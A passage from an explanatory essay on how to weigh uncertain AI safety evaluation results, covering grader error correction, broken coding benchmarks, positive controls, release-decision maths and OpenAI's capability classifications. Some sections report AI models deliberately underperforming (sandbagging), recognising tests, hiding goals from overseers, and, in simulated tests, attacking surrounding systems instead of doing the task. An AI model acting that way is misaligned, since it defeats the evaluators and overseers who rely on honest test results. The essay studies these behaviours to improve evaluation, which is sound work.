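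This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it may seem, because harmful requests ought to look different from ordinary ones. The comparison would have come out the same way even if AdvBench perfectly matched what attackers send. Kaur acknowledges this, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow the more useful comparison. Kaur thinks building one should come before enlarging the existing benchmarks.

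### Where the rates come from

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from a security company's laboratory. Such a company may have an interest in the conclusion that skilled attacks provide more evidence than large benchmarks, but readers can check the formula themselves. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and goes back to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on what doctors can conclude when nothing has gone wrong. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Eypasch and colleagues, who in 1995 urged medical researchers to report upper bounds for complications that had not yet occurred.

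The paper's applications are less secure. It places eight test suites on one scale of statistical power, although one of them, XSTest, uses 250 safe prompts to test whether a model refuses too much. The detection rates for campaigns are illustrative, not measured. According to a caption, the evidence from two of the campaign examples differs by two orders of magnitude, but the table gives 3.17 bits from one campaign and 2.92 bits from five, which is about a fivefold difference per campaign.

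The larger difficulty is that the harm rates are assumptions, and changing them can reverse the result. If the prompts are independent, the four flagged prompts out of 328 multiply the odds that the model is unacceptable by 3.1 when the assumed rates are 1 per cent for an unacceptable model and 0.5 per cent for an acceptable one. When the assumed rates are 2 and 1 per cent, the same count multiplies the odds by 0.60. The evaluator is asking a different question in each case, so she should decide which rates matter before she sees the count.

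She could spread her prior over all possible rates instead of choosing two. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2026) does this for ordinary benchmarks, replacing a model's average score with a probability distribution over its true success rate. The method also works for results with more than two possible grades, and testers can include earlier evidence in the prior.

For rare harms, the choice of prior has a very large effect. Under a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally probable, the probability that the harm rate is below 0.001 starts at 0.001 and rises to 0.41 after 520 clean attempts. Nearly all of this change comes from ruling out rates such as 5 or 50 per cent, which few people would have expected from a model that its developer was thinking of releasing. The same 520 attempts change the odds of a rate of 0.001 against a rate of 0.0005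 by a factor of only 0.77.

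## Measuring how reliable capability tests are

Most of the error rates in the running example, like Kaur's harm rates, are assumptions. Researchers have measured some of the ways capability tests go wrong, but an evaluator has to check what kind of figure a study provides before using it. Virtual evidence requires a likelihood, such as an error rate, and Jeffrey's rule requires a final credence, but many published figures are neither.

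### Broken tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model is given a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. After the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI picked 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these problems. The most common flaw was that the tests required a specific implementation detail. In one problem, the tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, so many correct solutions fail.

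The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and broken problems are likely to be overrepresented among those. It found 82 flawed problems, or 16.4 per cent of the 500 in the benchmark. The true share may be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

An evaluator can use both percentages, but for different purposes. If o3 fails one of the audited problems, 0.59 is a reasonable credence that the problem is flawed. That figure would be too high for a weaker model, which also fails many sound problems. If such a model failed 300 problems, including all 82 flawed ones, only 27 per cent of its failures would be on flawed problems. The 16.4 per cent is closer to a likelihood, because a programmer who could solve every problem as described would still fail roughly that share without seeing the hidden tests. Using 59.4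 per cent as the rate at which the benchmark rejects good work would probably overstate that rate more than threefold.

A model's failure on a problem that nobody could pass is no evidence either way about the model's ability. So a credence of 0.59 that the problem is flawed does not imply the same credence that the model would have solved a sound version.

OpenAI also found errors that inflate the models' scores. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem description, for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled that parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI did not estimate how often a pass came from memory, so the audit does not provide a false positive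 rate.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who checked their findings judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 per cent. The other 445 tasks did not receive the same scrutiny.

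This figure is neither a likelihood nor a final credence about any result. If 27.4 per cent of the tasks are broken, only 72.6 per cent are sound, so the best model, which passed 80.3 per cent, must have passed some broken ones. Some tests accept incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. To get error rates, OpenAI would have to separate the tasks that reject good solutions from those that accept bad ones.

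These audits covered public tests of ordinary programming. Outsiders can seldom audit a dangerous-capability suite because, as SecureBio notes, the most realistic tests may have to stay private. An evaluator can't assume that a private suite has the same share of broken tasks, but the SWE-bench cases give a reason to doubt that the share is zero. SWE-bench Verified itself came from a clean-up in which three experts reviewed every problem.

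### Errors by automated graders

Many evaluations use a second language model to grade the answers. The grader's sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Testers estimate both by having people label a sample of answers that the grader has also marked. Sensitivity and specificity are likelihoods, so testers can enter them as virtual evidence about a single answer or use them to correct the tested model's overall score.

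Suppose that a model answers a share θ of the questions correctly. The grader accepts some of these answers and wrongly accepts some of the others, so the raw score will on average be

raw score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

θ = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

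*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI graders. In one of its examples, the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so a raw score of 0.45 corresponds to a true score of 0.15/0.6 = 0.25. A raw score of 0.30 corresponds to a true score of zero, because this grader would accept 30 per cent of the answers from a model that got everything wrong. With these error rates, the raw score is on average too high for models whose true score is below 0.75 and too low for those above it.

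The correction also has a margin of error, which depends on how many answers people have labelled. Suppose the raw 0.45 comes from 500 answers, and the two rates come from 100 correct and 100 incorrect human-labelled answers. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true score of about 0.10 to 0.38. With a perfect grader, 500 answers would give the score to within about 4 percentage points. Most of the extra width here comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so the team should label more incorrect answers before it runs more tests.

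Published error rates for graders vary widely. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests whether attacks can get unsafe responses out of AI systems, reports that its grader judged 16.4 per cent of hazardous responses safe and 37.9 per cent of safe responses hazardous. Its designers had tuned it to miss few hazardous responses, even though this meant more false alarms. A "safe" verdict from this grader divides the odds that a response is hazardous by 3.8, while a "hazardous" verdict multiplies them by only 2.2. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a grader that decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a scientific paper was much more accurate, with a sensitivity of 87.1 per cent and a specificity of 96.8 per cent. The following table applies the correction to the same raw scores for all three graders.

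| Raw score | Lee and colleagues' example (0.90, 0.70) | Jailbreak grader (0.836, 0.621) | Criticism grader (0.871, 0.968) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 0 | below 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | below 0 | below 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.56 |

The correction changes low raw scores the most in proportion. Even with the good grader, a raw 5 per cent shrinks to about 2 per cent, while a raw 20 per cent hardly changes. This matters for dangerous capabilities, where evaluators often care about success rates of a few per cent. A corrected score below zero, which is impossible as a success rate, may be due to chance in a small sample, but the grader's error rates on this model may also differ from those on the labelled answers.

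### When the error rates do not carry over

Labelling is expensive, so testers would like to measure a grader's error rates once and use them for every model. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the test set and the labelled set. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this holds only if the grader's verdict depends solely on whether the answer is correct. If the verdict also depends on the model's style, the correction can make the estimate worse.

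Suppose two models both have a true score of 0.25, and the grader accepts 90 per cent of correct answers from either. It wrongly accepts 30 per cent of the first model's incorrect answers and 40 per cent of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more persuasively. The raw scores are 0.45 and 0.525. If the testers correct both scores using the rates they measured on the first model, they get 0.25 and 0.375. The correction widens the false gap between the models from 7.5 percentage points to 12.5.

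The gap grows because the formula divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Fiedler measured J for real graders on a multiple-subject benchmark. In mathematics, the grader Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on another's, which is close enough to use the same rates for both models. In biology, its J was 0.18 on the first model's answers and 0.53 on the second's. In one of the two subjects, using the same rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was the worse one.

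Safety graders face larger changes than a switch of model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested them on responses to adversarial prompts, which can be garbled or oddly phrased, and on models and kinds of harm for which they had not been validated. Good results on ordinary harmful responses often did not carry over, and performance was sometimes close to chance. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns against treating its absolute rates as precise and relies on comparing each system with a fixed reference. This comparison removes the grader's errors only to the extent that they are the same for the system and the reference.

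The remedy is to measure error rates separately wherever they may differ. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checks its grader against 600 responses labelled by people and breaks down the false positive and false negative rates by type of harm and by model, though it calls this breakdown preliminary. Each rate then rests on fewer labels, so an evaluator who wants a likelihood for one model on one kind of task may need new ones.

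A raw score of zero is harder to correct. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic check reported no failures, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects. If the check never reports a defect, its sensitivity is zero and its specificity is 1, so J is zero and the formula divides by zero. The check would then report zero defects whatever the true rate was.

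The grader in this case had often detected the problems, and in a set of 220 conversations it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But the pass-or-fail output ignored its notes and ratings, and reported a failure only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. This is a company's small study of its own product, and it concerns missed defects rather than missed capabilities. But an evaluator would have the same problem with a grader that never records a success.

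When successes are rare, a team can check by hand every answer the grader accepted, which removes the false positives, and label a random sample of the answers it rejected, instead of relying on the correction. If none of 300 sampled rejections is correct, the share of correct answers among all rejected answers is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

### Positive controls and elicitation

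Even with perfect tasks and a perfect grader, a test would give a misleading "fail" if the testers did not draw out the model's ability. Testers can detect this problem by running a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability, with the same prompts, tools and time limits as the new model. The share of control runs that end in "pass" estimates the detection rate, the likelihood needed in the formulas for a clean result.

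Suppose 20 different capable models take the suite and 18 pass. The estimated detection rate is 0.90, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.68 to 0.99. In the running example, the log reads "fail" for 74 per cent of models without the capability. If the evaluator keeps that figure, a "fail" lowers the probability of the capability from 0.20 to 0.033 at a detection rate of 0.90, but only to 0.098 at a rate of 0.68. To check the 74 per cent, she would need negative controls, which are models known to lack the capability.

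A control gives one number that covers every source of error, including capable models that would truly fail the suite. Without controls, she has to measure each source separately and combine the results. Suppose the suite were a single task with a 16 per cent chance of being flawed, a grader that rejected 10 per cent of correct answers, and prompts that failed to draw out the ability in 10 per cent of cases. If these faults were independent, a model that would truly pass would be logged as "pass" with probability 0.84 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.68. The chance of a false "fail" would be 0.32 instead of the assumed 0.2, and a "fail" would leave the probability of the capability at 0.109 instead of 0.081.

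The detection rate measured on controls can be misleading. It will be too high if the team chose its reference models because they had passed an earlier version of the suite, since that choice excludes capable models that the suite misses. Twenty runs of one reference model show how reliably the suite detects that model's capability, but provide little evidence about other models. Testing a cooperative control also doesn't measure the detection rate for a model that refuses or deliberately underperforms.

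Researchers can get round the last problem by training models to underperform, so that they know the models' true ability in advance. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, with teams from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. Better prompts did not reliably recover the hidden ability, but further training on a single correct demonstration of the task recovered it fully in both underperforming models in the main exercise.

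Two successes out of two are consistent with a true recovery rate as low as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The two models also came from the same base model, and Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that do so for reasons of their own. Even so, the finding is a good reason to include some training in an evaluation, because a model that still fails afterwards is less likely to be holding back. The training sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, so a higher score after training does not show that a model was holding back. This matters less for measuring what the model can do, since the evaluator wants the higher score in either case.

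### Test conditions as a source of variation

A suite does not have one reliability under all conditions. A model may do better with more time to reason, and some tasks are harder than others. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a statistical method from the UK AI Security Institute that estimates these effects together. In simplified form, its model for a test of AI agents is

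log odds of success = model + difficulty + effect of reasoning effort + task.

The method is hierarchical: it treats related quantities, such as the effects of different tasks, as draws from a common distribution. The estimate for a task with few results therefore also uses results from the other tasks, which makes it less likely to be extreme. This is useful when attempts are scarce, and a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

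Luettgau and colleagues applied it to GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with four models and about 11,650 results. The models usually passed every attempt at a task or failed every one, so ten attempts at one task give much less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks. A statistical model that let the success rate vary from task to task fitted the results better. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but it helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks, with no clear benefit on hard ones. A failure at low effort is therefore weaker evidence about o3-mini's ability than a failure at high effort, and the same adjustment for effort would not suit every model.

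The output is a probability distribution for the success rate, which an evaluator can turn into a final credence. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a safety threshold at 25 per cent correct, where a score of 24.9 should not count as harmless if 25.1 counts as risky. Suppose the suite in the running example has this threshold, and the analysis gives a bell curve centred on 22 per cent with a standard deviation of 4 points. An evaluator who used only the average would log a fail. But the probability that the true rate is above 25 per cent is 0.23, and if she uses this as the new probability of a true pass in Jeffrey's rule, her probability for the capability is 0.178. The 0.23 already includes the analysts' prior for the success rate, so she should check that this prior agrees with her own prior of 0.26 for a true pass.

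The distribution also covers only the conditions in the data. We can use it to estimate the effect of more reasoning effort if the testers tried several levels, but not the effect of a tool they never supplied. Since a true pass means a pass under full elicitation, 0.23 is probably too low if the testers did not try hard.

One of Luettgau and colleagues' rules for comparing models is unsafe for this purpose. Under the rule, two models are equivalent if the narrower of their 95 per cent intervals lies wholly inside the wider one. A barely tested model has a very wide interval, which could easily contain the narrow interval of a well-tested harmless model. The two models would then count as equivalent because of a lack of data.

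### Models that recognise a test

None of these measurements allows for a model that behaves differently because it recognises the test. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, the investigators could not reliably tell sandbagging models from ordinary ones, and the ten models in the study were too few to estimate a detection rate.

There is also little evidence of how often models do this of their own accord. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open-weight reasoning models tests that offered a chance to misbehave, and found none that reliably hid a goal from its overseers. Even if the 13 were a random sample, the result would be consistent with up to 21 per cent of such models doing so. The study measures models' inclinations, not their abilities, and Haroen and colleagues treat the rates they measured as lower bounds.

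Developers can count how often a model remarks that it is being tested, but this doesn't measure the test's error rate. A model may remark on the test in 30 per cent of runs and try equally hard in all of them, or it may underperform without mentioning the test. To allow for sandbagging, the evaluator earlier assumed separate rates of false "fail" entries, 0.4 for models with the capability and 0.2 for the others. Nobody has measured either rate for models that sandbag of their own accord, so she can only try a range of values and see how much her conclusion changes.

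### From test scores to the laboratory

Even a correct score is useful only if it reflects performance outside the test. For biology, the most direct check is an uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a real task with AI help than without it. SecureBio regards a randomised trial by Active Site as the only one so far that is large enough. In that trial, 153 novices worked in a biology laboratory, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Among those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

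In two groups of equal size, these percentages correspond to about four and five people. If AI help had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A headline of "no significant uplift" would therefore be a poor summary. SecureBio notes more generally that readers may take a result to mean "no risk" when the study could not detect the risk.

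A second analysis pooled the results of the individual laboratory tasks, which many more people completed. It estimated that AI help multiplied the rate of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so this is also a null result in the usual sense. But it can be reported as a distribution. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale that matches the interval gives roughly these probabilities:

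| Effect of AI help on the rate of success | Probability |
|---|---|
| Lowers it | 0.15 |
| Raises it, but less than doubles it | 0.72 |
| Multiplies it by 2 to 3 | 0.12 |
| More than triples it | 0.01 |

These final credences depend on the analysts' prior, so a reader with a different prior needs likelihood ratios. If the analysts' prior was fairly flat over this range, the reader can get these ratios by comparing heights on the curve. The results were about 0.9 times as probable if AI doubled the success rate as if it made no difference, so the trial is almost no evidence against a doubling. They were about a tenth as probable if AI tripled the rate, which makes the trial fair evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025.

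The trial also tested a different hypothesis from C, since it measured how much the models helped novices, not what the models could do themselves. A capable model may be of little use to someone who does not know what to ask it or lacks laboratory practice.

Models have improved since then, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Active Site plans further studies, but a large trial costs millions of dollars, while a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands to develop and much less to run again. SecureBio suggests using each trial to validate cheaper tests. If a trial's records show that a model failed to steer participants past a common laboratory mistake, testers can write a benchmark task about that mistake and give it to every new model. A few trials might show how strongly success on such tasks predicts success in the laboratory. An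 evaluator could use that estimate instead of guesses like the 0.9 and 0.1 that connect the suite to the capability in the running example.

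## From an uncertain result to a release decision

After the same "fail", the evaluator's probability that the model has the capability is 0.027 if she treats the failure as certain, 0.081 if the log is right 80 per cent of the time, and 0.160 if 0.80 is her final credence that the model failed. Whether a company should act differently on these figures depends on how much worse it thinks a wrong release would be than a needless delay.

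### The release rule

Suppose that the company can either release the model or hold it back. Releasing a model that has the capability costs L, and holding back a model that lacks it costs 1. The other two outcomes cost nothing. If p is the probability of the capability after the test, releasing has an expected cost of p × L and holding back has an expected cost of 1 − p. Releasing is at least as good when p × L ≤ 1 − p, or

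p / (1 − p) ≤ 1/L.

The company should therefore release only if the posterior odds of the capability are at most 1/L. Since the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the test result needs

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds).

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* derives the same rule and applies it to a regulator who considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a delay. Starting from even prior odds, the regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. The evaluator starts from odds of 1 to 4, so with the same L she needs a ratio of 0.04, which would divide her odds by 25. Her suite cannot provide this, because even certainty that the model would truly fail divides the odds by only 9. She would need a test more closely tied to the capability.

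L depends on the expected cost of a wrong release, and therefore on how likely that release is to end in disaster. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on which models need extra safeguards, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If releasing a capable model has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm that would cost $200 billion, and a needless delay costs $1 billion, then L is 20. If the chance is 1 per cent, L is 2.

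### When the choice of method changes the decision

| L | Highest probability at which to release | Failure certain (0.027) | Log right 80 per cent of the time (0.081) | Final credence of 0.80 (0.160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | release | release | release |
| 10 | 0.091 | release | release | hold back |
| 20 | 0.048 | release | hold back | hold back |
| 50 | 0.020 | hold back | hold back | hold back |

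All three answers permit release when L is below about 5.2. Between 5.2 and 11.4, the company should hold the model back only if 0.80 is a final credence. From 11.4 to 36, only an evaluator who treats the failure as certain would release the model, and above 36 none would. If L is below 4, the prior of 0.20 is enough to permit release without the "fail".

Suppose that the log is right 80 per cent of the time, so that 0.081 is the correct figure. A company that treats the failure as certain may then release a model it should hold back. When L is close to 36, this raises the expected loss by about as much as two needless delays would. A company that mistakes the 80 per cent for a final credence may hold back a model it should release, but this mistake is less serious because it never adds more than half the loss from one needless delay.

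The company may not need exact error rates to decide. The check on 20 models left the probability of the capability between 0.033 and 0.230. Anywhere in that range, a company with an L of 3 could release and one with an L of 30 should hold back. Only companies with an L between about 3.3 and 29 would gain from measuring the error rates more precisely before deciding.

A company can also test again before it decides. Suppose L is 10 and the probability of the capability is 0.081, so releasing now has an expected loss of 0.81. If a second run errs independently of the first, it has a 75 per cent chance of producing a "fail", which would lower the probability to 0.041. A "pass" would raise the probability back to 0.20, and the company would hold the model back. Averaged over both results, the expected loss falls to 0.51. The second run is therefore worthwhile if the loss from running it is less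 than about 0.3 times the loss from a needless delay.

### Releasing with safeguards

Companies can also release the model with safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and restricted access. These lower L but do not change the probability that the model has the capability.

Suppose that L is 100 without safeguards, and that safeguards would prevent 98 per cent of the expected harm. L then falls to 2, and the company could release the model even at the prior of 0.20. The decision would no longer depend on the capability test. It would depend on the 98 per cent figure, which someone has to measure.

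Safeguards inconvenience honest users and take computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. If the loss from safeguards is a tenth of the loss from a needless delay, a company with an L of 100 should prefer releasing with safeguards to releasing without them whenever the probability of the capability is above 0.001. All three of the evaluator's answers are far above that, so her choice of method would not affect the decision to add safeguards, though it could matter a great deal for an unprotected release.

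L also depends on what other companies have released, because a model adds less risk if attackers can already use an equally capable one. The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards. Since every developer could use this argument, the framework requires OpenAI to announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

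### Precautionary classifications

Developers seldom publish a probability or an L. OpenAI's framework has two levels for each kind of dangerous capability. "High" means a model significantly increases existing risks, and "Critical" means it creates a new kind of threat. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and uses what the framework calls "holistic judgment" to advise the company's leaders on whether a model has reached either level.

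OpenAI wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of capable models that the test flags. Precision is the share of flagged models that are capable, which also depends on how common the capability is. OpenAI's framework sets no target for either, and no probability at which a threshold counts as crossed.

OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025. The *ChatGPT agent system card* describes this as a precaution, taken without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI used the same wording for gpt-5-thinking. In February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time.

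Such a statement puts only loose limits on the probability that the model has the capability. The probability is presumably below about 0.95 without definitive evidence, and above some lower figure (0.001 in the example) if the company thinks the safeguards are worth their cost. A reader therefore learns very little about whether the model probably has the capability.

A release decision can still be sensible when the evaluation result is uncertain. Fortune (2025) quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who could not say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought it "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive mitigations. His judgement was about losses, and it could be right even if the agent probably lacked the capability.

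A classification can also change without any change in the evidence. According to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, the agent did about as well on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests as earlier models such as o3, but OpenAI's claim of safety depended on its safeguards for the first time. Similar scores cannot by themselves explain the new classification. OpenAI may have become less willing to take the risk, or it may have decided that the same scores meant more in an agent that could use a terminal. The published wording fits both explanations.

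### From "cannot rule out" to "we now believe"

In August 2026 OpenAI had to classify an unreleased model, Astra. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company believed Astra met the threshold.

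| Wording | What it could mean as a probability | What it leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|
| No "definitive evidence", treated as High | Below near certainty, but high enough to justify safeguards | Both limits |
| "Cannot rule out" Critical | Above some small figure | The figure |
| "Preliminary evidence" that it "may meet" Critical | The evidence has raised the probability | The starting point and the size of the increase |
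| "We now believe" it meets Critical | Above one half, and probably well above | How far above |
| High rather than Critical, as OpenAI classed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol | Critical is improbable enough to act as if it were absent | How improbable, and whether tests showed an inability or only failed to find the ability |

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is true of almost any model. The evaluator in the running example could not rule out the capability before the test, or after it, when the probability was 0.027. The phrase was somewhat informative in Astra's case because OpenAI linked it to strong results in its latest internal evaluations, so the probability had presumably gone up, but readers still could not tell whether it had reached 0.05 or 0.50.

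OpenAI acted on the weaker wording by tightening security, monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and pausing internal work on the model that did not meet the new controls. This fits a large L, since a company that fears a very harmful mistake should act well before it believes the model is dangerous. But the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical cyber level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it is unclear whether a finding of "cannot rule out" triggers that requirement. OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update it again before any model reached Critical. According to Constantin, the company was rewriting it by 18 August.

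The evidence in September was much stronger. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

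Leaked answers cannot explain the discovery of unknown flaws, so these successes are close to hard evidence about the systems Astra attacked. Extending that result from a browser and an operating system to "many" critical systems seems a fair inference, because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended kinds of software. The published examples do not establish it on their own, however.

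Under the simple release rule, a company that is certain a model has the capability should never release it, because the rule includes no loss from withholding a capable model. OpenAI planned to release Astra anyway, at first limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. Withholding a capable model does deprive people of benefits, such as help for defenders in finding flaws in their own systems. Once the capability is nearly certain, the company has to weigh those benefits against the chance that its safeguards will fail.

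The evidence about safeguards needs the same care as the evidence about capabilities. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to get past its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tests that tempted a model to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Astra's result is another null result, and its strength as evidence depends on how many independent tests were run and whether Astra recognised them as tests.

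A developer also makes more than one decision about a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides its safeguards between research, internal use and external release. L may differ at each stage, so the same probability could justify further research in a sealed environment but not a public release.

### Tests that find only a lower bound

OpenAI's framework treats the result of any one elicitation attempt as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. Yet if automated test results stay below their preset levels, the advisory group may conclude that the model does not have High capability and recommend no further action, or it may ask for a deeper investigation.

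In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model mathematically how informative such a lower bound is. They assume that danger lies on a single scale and that a system's true level is y. Tests for levels above y never detect danger, so there are no false alarms. Tests for levels up to y may or may not detect it. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level they detect, so it can be too low but never too high.

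If the tests detect danger at a constant rate k along the scale, the probability that they find nothing at or above a threshold T, when the true level y is above T, is

e^(−k × (y − T)).

A system that is only just over the threshold will therefore usually escape detection. Since a system below the threshold never triggers a false alarm, this probability is also the likelihood ratio of a null result:

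| How far the system is above the threshold | Sensitive tests (k = 2) | Weak tests (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

Suppose a company has the evaluator's prior odds of 1 to 4 and an L of 20, so it needs a likelihood ratio of 0.2 or less. A null result is strong enough only against the possibility that the system is at least 0.8 above the threshold with the sensitive tests, or at least 3.2 above it with the weak tests.

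On average, the estimate falls short of the true level by about 1/k. If sensitive tests detect danger up to 4.6 and the threshold is 5, the system appears to be below the threshold, but adding the expected shortfall of 0.5 puts it above, at 5.1. With the weak tests, the corrected figure would be 6.6. A company that acts on the highest level it has detected will therefore tend to act late, so it should either correct the estimate or set its trigger below the level at which harm begins.

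Bova and colleagues also examine the effect of less testing at higher levels of danger. They use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. With weak tests along the whole scale, evaluators have just under a 10 per cent chance of never detecting that the threshold has been crossed. If the detection rate drops to 0.1 beyond level 6, that chance rises to about 40 per cent. If the threshold lies beyond the point where the detection rate drops, the chance exceeds 80 per cent.

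If evaluators move all the tests above the threshold, they cannot see danger approaching and may have too little time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. They also warn that competition may reduce spending on new tests after a good start. The early tests would track danger well for a while, and people might keep trusting null results after AI systems had outgrown the tests.

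A null result from limited testing should therefore sometimes lead to policy action. If a new system looks safe after limited testing but users have started to report minor problems, Bova and colleagues would assume that evaluators have underestimated the risk and would fund tests for more severe dangers than those reported. If estimates are nearing the threshold and stronger systems are about to appear, they suggest that a government consider gaining time by requiring developers to scale up in small steps.

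The numbers in this model are illustrative. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer detection rates from evaluations by Apollo Research and METR. They accept that false alarms happen in practice and that the rate of missed dangers may change as AI systems improve. The formula also gives evaluators an independent chance of detection at each level of danger, so it overstates the evidence from a null result when one fault affects all the tests.

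### Fixed thresholds or explicit probabilities

A company can avoid calculating a posterior by fixing a test score in advance and acting if a model reaches it. This rule is simple, and outsiders can check whether the company followed it. It also leaves less room for argument after an unwelcome result. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the barriers to good testing. They describe people dismissing early warnings as false positives and then looking for reasons to justify the dismissal, often under a tight deadline.

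A posterior is easier to dispute because it depends on the prior. Suppose L is 20 and the evaluator's posterior is 0.081, so the company should hold the model back. If someone persuades the company that the prior should have been 0.12 instead of 0.20, it can release the model after the same "fail". Few people could say with confidence that 0.12 was unreasonable, and a company that wants to release the model has a strong incentive to accept it.

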